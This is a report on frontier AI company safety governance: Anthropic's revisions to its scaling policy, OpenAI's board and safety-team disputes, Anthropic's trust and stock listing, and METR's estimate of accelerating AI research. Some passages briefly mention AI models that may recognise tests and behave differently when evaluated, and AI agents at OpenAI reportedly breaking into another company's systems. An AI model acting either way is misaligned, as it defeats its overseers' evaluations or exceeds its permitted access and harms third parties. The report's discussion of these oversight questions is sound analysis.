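The central sentence of the 2023 policy, quoted by Mowshowitz, committed Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. The only exception was for extreme emergencies. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the commitment but widened the exception. Under section 7.1.7 of version 2, it might lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer created a serious risk to the world by passing, or being about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little danger. If it used this exception, it would acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own systems, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

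OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, under which it may relax its safeguards if it can confirm that another developer has released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's clause set no minimum for the company's own safeguards and could apply before the rival had crossed the threshold, but Anthropic promised to campaign for regulation and OpenAI did not.

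Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. If a model could help a well-funded team of experts make a weapon far deadlier than COVID-19, Anthropic promises to extend its ASL-3 protections to more kinds of misuse and to tell policymakers which threats worry it most. It recommends that every frontier company go further and make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not steal or misuse the model. This would probably require what the research organisation RAND calls Security Level 4, which is meant to protect a model from theft by states. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

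| Situation | Version 1 (2023) | Version 2 (2024) | Version 3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model crosses a threshold before the safeguards are ready | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | Largely the same promise | Anthropic weighs risks against benefits and publishes its reasons; it promises to delay only in two special situations |
| A rival goes ahead without similar safeguards | Anthropic may loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency | Anthropic may lower its safeguards, but must admit the danger and lobby for regulation | Anthropic has no duty to follow its own recommendations for the industry |
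| Foreign states try to steal the most capable models | Anthropic leaves the standard for later | Staff expect to need protection against them at the next level | Anthropic recommends such protection to the whole industry |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which version 3.0 defines as one that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard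 it could copy at similar cost, but not necessarily to delay for it.

These provisions don't cover the situation Anthropic considers likely, in which several companies are closely matched and some are careless. They also let Anthropic proceed when it is uncertain, whereas uncertainty previously required more caution. In May 2025, Anthropic had to strengthen its safeguards because it could not show that its model was below the threshold. Now it must delay only if it has good evidence about its rivals, and Karnofsky writes that it is very hard to know what precautions rivals take or what their unreleased models can do.

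### Published goals and risk reports

In place of the old promise, Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals it calls "ambitious but achievable", and grades itself on them. Under the policy, these are not "hard commitments". One goal was to build an internal method that found jailbreaks in its chemical and biological filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. Anthropic set this goal in February 2026 with "moderate confidence" and a target date of 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it completed the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the results of rewards it offered between April and September.

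This goal had a date, a benchmark and some chance of failure, so it was easier to check than many of the promises made in 2023. But Anthropic itself chose the goal and judged the result.

Anthropic also has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all released models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. In it, Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits of continuing justify the dangers. If the decision to continue depends heavily on the argument that rivals are creating similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve it. Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions.

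Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its assessment of misaligned models on eight claims. One is that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned in all circumstances without Anthropic knowing. The report also lists ways the assessment could be wrong, for example if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Outsiders can examine and dispute each claim, but even a frightening conclusion would not oblige Anthropic to pause. Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, liked the emphasis on transparent reporting but worried that without clear thresholds for action, danger could rise slowly, with no single moment that caused alarm.

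Anthropic had amended version 3 four times by July 2026, and it still listed version 3.4 as current in early December. In April it added a statement, which it called a clarification, that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer in cases the competitor provisions do not cover. Other amendments gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. A July amendment narrowed guaranteed access to a completely unredacted Risk Report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

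The definition of a highly capable model has been harder to settle. In April Anthropic specified that AI must double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, not just researchers' productivity. If computing power and better algorithms together normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the rate means a gain of about 81 times, equal to two normal years of progress. In July Anthropic added that a model does not cross the threshold if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, even if progress is dramatically faster than it would be without AI. A model also qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. These changes support Karnofsky's view that precise thresholds are difficult to write in advance, but they show that Anthropic can still change the conditions for outside review and delay as models approach them.

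### Anthropic's verdict on its own strategy

When it announced version 3, Anthropic also assessed how well the original theory of change had worked. As Mowshowitz summarises it, the policy had led the company to build stronger safeguards and implement ASL-3, and had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. Legislators in California and New York had then put the idea of such frameworks into law. Anthropic thought two other hopes had failed, because tests had not produced agreement about how dangerous the models were and governments had acted slowly, especially at the federal level. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, wrote that the company had "misjudged what the environment would look like".

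The successes were smaller than the original plan required. Karnofsky noted that much of the most promising regulation consisted of requiring developers to have a safety policy, but he did not think any government had come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause. One reader objected that the European Union's code of practice already tells developers to proceed only if they find the risks acceptable. But developers still make that judgment themselves, using a method much like the one in their own policies.

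The failure to reach agreement did more damage to the strategy. METR's 2023 escape clause had assumed that a company could tell the authorities its systems were creating immediate catastrophic risk, and that the authorities might then act. Karnofsky now thinks this was a mistake, because there is a large "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot convince others that it is high. A company that stops when it enters the grey zone therefore stops long before it can persuade others to do the same. Anthropic's biology tests had left it in the grey zone for more than nine months after it switched on ASL-3.

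### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky had been pushing to rewrite the policy since February 2025, mainly because he thought parts of the old version were making Anthropic's safety work worse. He wrote that neither a sudden rise in danger nor new disappointment with politics had prompted the rewrite.

He counted the protections against jailbreaks as a partial success. To keep the filters working, Anthropic needed help from engineers, staff who handled customer complaints and companies that sold Claude on other platforms, many of whom had other priorities. The written goal gave them a common reason to cooperate, and he believed Anthropic would have achieved less without it. He was less sure that the goal deserved so much of their time.

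The effect on security was mixed. Staff put a lot of work into a few measures, such as limits on how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems, and perhaps neglected more ordinary defences. They also disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some believed it had to prevent even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thought Anthropic would probably have met without some of the new controls. The May 2025 amendment on insiders may therefore have settled a real disagreement, though Anthropic chose the easier standard.

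Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Most people understood the policy to require protection against state-backed thieves by then. Karnofsky saw no way to provide it in time except by pausing, possibly for years, or by restricting models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Because the goal seemed so far out of reach, staff had lost the urgency they had felt about ASL-3. He compared this to running a five-kilometre race, which he finishes faster when he aims for a personal record than for a world record.

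He also thought a long pause by Anthropic alone would do harm. In the political conditions of early 2026, he expected it to look like a false alarm and to help rivals raise money and recruit staff. He believed whoever leads a race can most credibly propose a draw, and that Anthropic would lose this advantage by pausing. He did not rule out a pause under other conditions, and has a private document describing when one might be right. But he had very little confidence that anyone could specify those conditions in advance well enough to bind a company to them.

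Version 3 officially attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which each company would be safer if all took precautions but would lose too much by acting alone. Karnofsky does not think the race fits that description, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, good examples and voluntary agreements will have little effect on those companies, and only a law will stop them. Semafor reported at the time that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators.

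Williams and Freund argue that, by its own logic, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. One of Karnofsky's readers made the same point more sharply, complaining that Amodei often opened his essays by dismissing a pause, and that a company could hardly cite a lack of political will when its own leader was contributing to it. Karnofsky accepted that "we can't leave this up to the companies", and thought the new policy made that clear to regulators. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei proposed federal legislation that would include speed limits on AI development, but he still opposed a pause.

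### Do costly triggers corrupt the tests?

Karnofsky's most original argument is that the old policy could bias Anthropic's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds could have forced the company to stop or slow down, which would have been enormously damaging and, in his opinion, of little benefit to the public. He felt strong pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions, but he wished it did not face that pressure.

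The same staff with the same evidence could reach different conclusions about whether a model has crossed a threshold, depending on what the company must do if it has. Suppose testers think there is a 60 percent chance that it has. If the company would only have to run a few more filters, they can easily say that the model has crossed the threshold. If the company would have to go a year without a new model, their managers will have good reason to question each test and ask for more tests, and may sincerely believe they are being careful.

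Anthropic's conduct loosely fits this argument. It stopped judging its models to be below the biology threshold when ASL-3 was almost ready, but continued to judge them below the threshold for AI research. However, crossing the AI research threshold would probably not have caused a pause either, and the models may have been better at biology than at AI research.

The argument also confirms much of what critics said in 2023. Habryka warned that a company with billions of dollars at stake would keep adjusting a model until it passed. Karnofsky agrees that high stakes distort a company's judgement, and he proposes lowering them. The obvious alternative is to keep the commitment to pause and have an outsider decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, as regulators do in other dangerous industries.

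Karnofsky replies that almost no suitable judges exist yet. They would need access to confidential information, the standing to criticise Anthropic publicly, and no ties to the company. That independence is hard to find because Anthropic's employees have many friends in AI safety and may donate to the same nonprofits that would review it. This is a good reason to introduce outside review gradually, but a weaker reason to drop the commitment to pause first, since Anthropic could have kept it while looking for judges. Karnofsky answers that staff could not work towards two incompatible sets of goals, and that dropping the commitment at the last possible moment would have looked much worse.

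Version 3 still leaves Anthropic some incentive not to declare a model highly capable, because doing so may require it to accept an outside review and, if Anthropic is far ahead, a delay.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy, and its board approved the new version. Anthropic wrote in version 3 that the situation it feared, having to choose between stopping and letting careless rivals go ahead, had "not yet arisen". It therefore withdrew the commitment before having to act on it. Jared Kaplan denied that this was a U-turn.

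Karnofsky's earlier writing supports his claim that he never saw the promise as absolute. In his 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper, he suggested that companies reserve the right to stop following their commitments if someone who ignored such rules was close to building a more capable model. He said he had always expected the policies to work by influencing law, and that he would never have agreed that only their details could change. A reader pointed out that the same paper uses the words "we will delay" to define these commitments, which sounds unconditional. The two passages are compatible, but someone who read only the definition would have expected a firmer promise.

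Others at Anthropic had described the policy less carefully. Oliver Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that it bound the company like a sailor tied to a mast. By his account, they said they were aiming for security against state hackers and were prepared to pause if they could not achieve it. When he asked about an earlier understanding that Anthropic would not push AI capabilities forward, he says, employees contrasted that vague idea with the RSP's explicit commitments. He made an exception for Karnofsky, whose private comments he had found clear and consistent. Ruben Bloom, who also works on LessWrong, reported that Anthropic employees reassured him in 2022 that the company would not push the frontier, but later pointed to the RSP instead.

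Most of these conversations were private, but one exchange from 2023 is public. A critic complained that Anthropic's policy did not make clear when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the central sentence, and accused the critic of not having read the document. Hubinger now says that people have misunderstood this reply. He says he meant that the policy stated its conditions, not that Anthropic would never change them.

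Habryka answers that the policy left out the most important condition, which was whether Anthropic's leaders would still think a pause was a good idea when the time came. Hubinger's distinction is a fair reading of his own words, but the critic had asked when Anthropic would really pause, and an honest answer in 2023 would have mentioned that the company could rewrite the conditions first. Hubinger also said that people should now place less weight on his original case for RSPs, because it depended on governments turning them into law, which he considered extremely unlikely.

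Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, conceded more, writing that the first policy's text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had presented a "much more ironclad view" of the commitments than version 3 reflects. He said that this was poor judgement, including on his part, and that it deserved criticism. But he thought the new policy was better, and that no version had defined what a "commitment" was or what should follow if Anthropic broke one. He also agreed with Hubinger that critics had taken the 2023 exchange out of context.

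Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, asked Thomas what Anthropic had gained from the stronger impression. He suggested that the company had used it to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary rules when governments were considering stricter ones. Thomas thought it had probably been used to dismiss critics at times, and accepted that the policy had played some part in recruitment. He disputed the claim about voluntary rules because he thought Anthropic had meant its example to make legislation more likely. People may have chosen jobs partly because of an assurance that turned out to be weaker than it sounded, though none of this shows that anyone set out to deceive them.

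Williams and Freund also found that Anthropic had given the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it, but they came to see the revision more favourably than at first. In their view, Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and later use the escape clause, or drop it openly and publish more about its risks. They preferred the third option, though they worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more unilaterally, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing very capable models.

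Some of the harshest critics agreed that Anthropic was right not to carry out the old policy. Habryka called the policy unworkable and said the company should never have published it. He wanted Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, but thought that stopping because of an ill-considered promise would only make it look self-sabotaging. He still wanted people to hold the company responsible for breaking its word. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much to trust Anthropic's next promises.

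### What a revisable commitment is worth

A commitment can be real even if whoever made it can later change it. A law binds people until the legislature repeals it, and the RSP similarly obliged Anthropic to follow its current text and announce any changes. Because of this obligation, staff worked hard to meet the ASL-3 standard while it was in force.

A promise that a company can revise gives much less assurance about what it will do later, because the company can compare the cost of keeping the promise with the cost of changing it. Suppose weakening a policy would cost a company 50 million dollars, through staff who leave and customers who lose trust. If it considers only money, it will keep a promise that costs 20 million and revise one that costs 500 million. Anthropic's record looks much like this. It built the filters and security controls that it could afford, and removed the requirement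 that might have stopped its work for years, which was the one safety campaigners cared about most.

Karnofsky denies that Anthropic can revise its policy whenever it likes, because this revision took a year of hard work, but the policy does not require that work. The board can still approve a change after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic does not have to publish the new text until the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning. Anthropic could make its promises more dependable by giving a year's notice before weakening them, or by requiring the consent of a body it does not control.

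In version 3, Anthropic says it will try not to weaken its Roadmap goals "simply because we are unable to achieve them". The February revision would have had difficulty meeting that standard, since Karnofsky described the security goals for the next level as "not close to achievable". Anthropic had other reasons for the revision, including its belief that stopping alone would make the world less safe. Version 3 describes the old policy as a commitment to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. That description is hard to reconcile with the view that the commitment had always depended on rivals, although the escape clause had been in the policy since 2024.

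Anthropic followed its own rules for amending the policy but withdrew an assurance that its employees had encouraged others to rely on. Supporters who had expected the company to delay if its safeguards were not ready can no longer cite the policy as their reason.

Anthropic may still choose to hold back a model. In November 2026, it paused general release of new advanced models so that safeguards could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Mowshowitz had promised in April to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period in a way that significantly hurt the company, but by early December the release pause was only days old.

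## Did company governance protect safety goals?

Anthropic's board approved the 2026 policy that dropped the commitment to pause, so it matters who in a company can reject such a change. Supporters of safety-led companies relied partly on unusual legal structures, in which people with no financial stake choose the directors or can overrule them. They also relied on internal safety teams with enough resources and standing to object. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried both, and OpenAI's arrangements have been tested harder so far.

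### OpenAI's promise to stand aside

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its 2018 charter defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that a race in the late stages of AGI development would leave no time for safety precautions, so it made an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

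OpenAI decides whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close it is to building AGI. Someone could argue that Anthropic met the condition in 2026, when it was arguably in the lead and had the best grade in the Future of Life Institute's safety index. OpenAI could reply that Anthropic is not careful enough or that OpenAI is just as close. Outsiders therefore can't show that OpenAI has broken the promise, but they have also seen no sign that it has restrained the company. The promise has also become much harder to keep, because OpenAI had no shareholders in 2018 and now has many.

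### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns, at 100 times the investment for the earliest investors. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and had a duty to OpenAI's mission, and OpenAI warned investors that it might be wise to think of their money as a donation. The independent directors held no shares, so they were supposed to be able to overrule the business, and even dismiss its chief executive, without losing money.

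On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the employee revolt and heavy investor pressure that followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

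OpenAI's directors had the legal power they were supposed to have, but they could not make their decision last. If they had held out, they might have controlled a company with almost no employees. Many employees also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares valued the company at about $86 billion.

It is less clear that the board was defending caution against profit. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI, found a breakdown in trust and concluded that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the decision. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both accounts may be right, since directors who cannot rely on what a chief executive tells them cannot supervise safety, even if no particular product worries them.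 The board might have kept more of the staff's support if it had explained its decision better. Still, the episode is strong evidence that the power to dismiss a chief executive is not enough to protect safety goals when the staff can leave with him.

### Computing power for safety research

In July 2023 OpenAI had set up a team called Superalignment to work out, within four years, how to control systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who later voted to dismiss Altman. OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over the four years. The promise was supposed to protect long-term research from product teams that wanted the same chips.

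Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to products. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that month that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. He relied on unnamed people familiar with the team's work, but Leike's public complaint is consistent with their account.

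The wording of the promise makes it hard to say whether OpenAI kept it. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, it had to supply 20 units over four years, but it could supply five a year or leave most of them to the end. If its computing power grew to 1,000 units by 2027, those 20 units would be only 2 percent of the total. On the most generous reading, OpenAI has until July 2027 to deliver. But less than a year after making the promise, it dissolved the team that was supposed to use the computing power. Anyone who had joined because of the promise had good reason to feel misled.

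Leike joined Anthropic soon afterwards. A safety team's main leverage is the threat that its members will leave, but here that threat did not get the team the chips.

### What the nonprofit kept

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would own shares in it and run charitable projects. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI completed the restructuring that October.

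The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company, and investors' returns no longer have a cap. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Its safety and security committee can demand safeguards and stop a model's release. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.

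The foundation might not have these considerable powers if state officials had not intervened. At first, however, every foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board, so the directors were mostly supervising themselves. There appears to be no public case of the committee stopping a release.

### The dismissals of October 2026

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 2 October Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported that an internal investigation had found they mishandled sensitive information, some of which may have gone to an outside safety organisation. A week later, according to Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI publicly defended its decision,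 accusing the three of a "breach of trust" and of violating clear policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details of what the researchers had done.

The researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents at another company, Hugging Face. Korbak said talking to METR was his job and that he had received no further explanation. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models open to monitoring. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three researchers for putting safety ahead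 of its near-term corporate interests.

These accounts conflict mainly about motive. An employee doing useful safety work can still break a confidentiality rule, and a company can enforce a genuine rule selectively. To judge between the accounts, outsiders would need to know what the researchers shared, whether a manager had approved it, and how OpenAI treated similar breaches by staff who did not work on safety.

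Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, the dismissals may weaken outside oversight. Evaluators depend on employees to explain what happened inside a company, and employees who have seen a colleague lose his job after talking to an evaluator will probably say less. The three researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated about their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company. They addressed the letter to the groups that are supposed to oversee OpenAI, whose response will be a useful test of that oversight.

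### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tried to build safeguards into its ownership structure. It first became a Delaware public benefit corporation, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), so its directors may consider the public's interests as well as those of shareholders. This helps protect directors from lawsuits by investors who dislike a costly safety decision. But it does not force them to be cautious, and under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance between these interests.

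The Long-Term Benefit Trust was supposed to push Anthropic to be cautious. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as an independent body of five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and elect their own successors. The Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. Anthropic increased that number in stages to a majority of the board. The directors oversee the executives, who decide which models to train and release.

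Anthropic's trustees influence most decisions only indirectly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the company's prospectus explicitly denies them authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the company, and it must notify them before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. But *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, says the Trust can block important decisions under undisclosed terms. Outsiders cannot tell how far that power extends without seeing the agreement that governs the Trust.

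By 2026 the Trust was entitled to choose four of the seven directors, but its directors were not always a majority in practice. Jay Kreps, one of the four, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in late October. That left six directors: three chosen by the Trust, one chosen by investors, and the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, points out that if the board tied, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally cast the deciding vote. The Trust's directors therefore could not outvote the others for about five months, though the trustees could have solved this by filling the seat.

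The trustees' expertise has also changed. The original five included Paul Christiano, who left in 2024. In October 2026 the trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the group still looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Experienced outsiders may be better at standing up to executives than AI researchers with friends at the company, but they may also depend more on the company to tell them what is dangerous.

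### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) sold or helped existing owners sell 1.127 billion shares at 83 dollars each, about 93.5 billion dollars in total. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, had expected the listing to put increasing pressure on the company's unusual structure. The Trust kept its right to choose most of the board, but the other votes changed considerably:

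| Power | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Electing four of the seven directors | The Trust | The Trust, though employees can decide a dispute over one of them |
| Electing the other three | Common shareholders elect two and preferred shareholders one | The founders normally decide all three |
| Deciding general shareholder votes | Holders of voting shares | The founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes and the public at most 49.9 |

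The seven founders own their 50.1 percent through a single share, Class F, held by a company they control. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that issuing new stock cannot dilute it, and that it lapses once that company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. After that, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. A hostile buyer could not then replace all the elected directors at once. The Trust's share has no expiry date.

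The listing therefore did not give control of Anthropic to investors who might demand profit before safety. But those investors can still sell their shares, and a falling price would hurt employees who own stock and make it harder for the company to raise money. Each founder also has a large stake, about 240 million ordinary shares worth roughly 20 billion dollars at the offering price, though each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. Much of the commercial pressure comes from competition anyway. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's main business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this plan fails.

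The employees' new vote could matter most in a serious dispute. One of the Trust's four directors holds a "designated" seat. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) explains that if the Trust names someone to that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and let employees decide. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee.

Suppose the trustees want to replace the designated director with someone who would vote to stop a launch. If the committee refuses and the employees support the committee, the Trust can be sure of only three of the seven directors. This fits Mowshowitz's conclusion that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. In 2023, OpenAI's employees reversed a board decision without a formal vote. Anthropic's employees have a formal vote, which may prevent a similar revolt but makes it harder for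 trustees to prevail over popular founders.

### Has the Trust ever changed a decision?

There appears to be no public case of the Trust changing a decision about a model, a safeguard or a contract, but it has affected who sits on the board. Two directors in Trust-appointed seats, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee, a body much like the one the White House Accord calls for. Anthropic's rules required the board to consult the Trust before dropping the commitment to pause, and no trustee is on record as objecting. The trustees may have agreed with the change or obtained something in return. A later amendment let them request outside reviews, but nobody has said publicly that the trustees asked for the amendment.

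Defenders can reply that a good structure rarely has to act. If executives know that trustees can replace the directors, they may never propose a reckless release, and outsiders will see no conflict. This is plausible, and a lack of public conflict is only weak evidence against it. Suppose an effective trust would clash publicly with management in 20 percent of years, and a powerless one in 2 percent. Someone who starts with even odds that the Trust is effective should lower that estimate only to about 35 percent after three years without a public clash.

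Supporters who rely on this reply should say what evidence they would expect to find. Anthropic could publish the notices it sends to the trustees, after a delay long enough to protect its secrets, and record what happened to each proposal. Former trustees and directors could describe plans that executives dropped because they expected opposition. Dated memos would be more convincing than memories, since everyone involved has a reason to remember the Trust as effective.

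Researchers could also compare executives' decisions over time. If fear of the Trust restrains them, they should take more risks when it is weak, such as in the months after Kreps resigned, and fewer once it has a full majority. But a few months contain too few decisions for a reliable comparison, and the approaching listing may also have changed the executives' behaviour. Comparing Anthropic with companies that have no such trust is no easier, because Anthropic's founders might have been just as cautious without one.

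The evidence would be much better if the founders had wanted to go ahead and the Trust's directors had stopped them, because the founders' own caution could not explain that result. In October 2026, loops asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a related voting agreement. Publishing them would at least let outsiders see what the trustees could do in such a dispute.

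## Did the leading companies slow down?

Many people who supported safety-led companies expected them to slow AI progress, or at least not speed it up. In November 2026 METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had until October 2025. Later that month Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

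### The belief that Anthropic would not push the frontier

Around 2022, many people who worried about AI believed that Anthropic would study models about as strong as the best available, but would not build stronger ones. Anthropic appears never to have published a promise to that effect. The closest it came was in *Core views* (March 2023), where it wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and so generally did not publish research that would. It had also held back the first Claude in 2022. A company could withhold research and delay a release and still train the strongest model in the world.

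The stronger assurance seems to have spread in conversation. Ruben Bloom says employees gave it to him in 2022, and Oliver Habryka remembers a similar understanding. Both men described these exchanges years later, after they had become critical of the company, and outsiders have no text from the time to check their accounts against.

The belief became hard to hold in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and reported that it beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. The bet that Lawfare quotes, on having "safety-focused labs at the frontier", is also hard to reconcile with staying behind. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei conceded that Anthropic had made many mistakes in weighing the influence a leader has against the acceleration a leader causes. He added in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

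This footnote gives critics something to object to. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, and that it could run the race to the top from second place. Amodei thinks the company's record supports its strategy. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he has cited the company's decisions to hold back Mythos for four months and to turn away firms under Chinese control. Anthropic lost customers because of those decisions, but they did not stop it from training its next models.

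Some people joined or funded Anthropic because they expected it to stay off the frontier, and it did not. It is much harder to show that the company broke its word, because their expectation went well beyond anything it had published.

### How METR measured the pace

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

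The published estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The figure depends on how METR analysed the data, and other reasonable choices gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models or because it tunes its models to such tests less than other companies do. METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. All of these figures are above 1, which suggests that Anthropic sped up, though by an uncertain amount.

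Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that someone who looked only at public models could see steady progress with one jump, at Mythos. Adding unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made a single jump a poor explanation. Outsiders who watch only product launches may therefore notice an acceleration late.

METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without AI would be about 1.2. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

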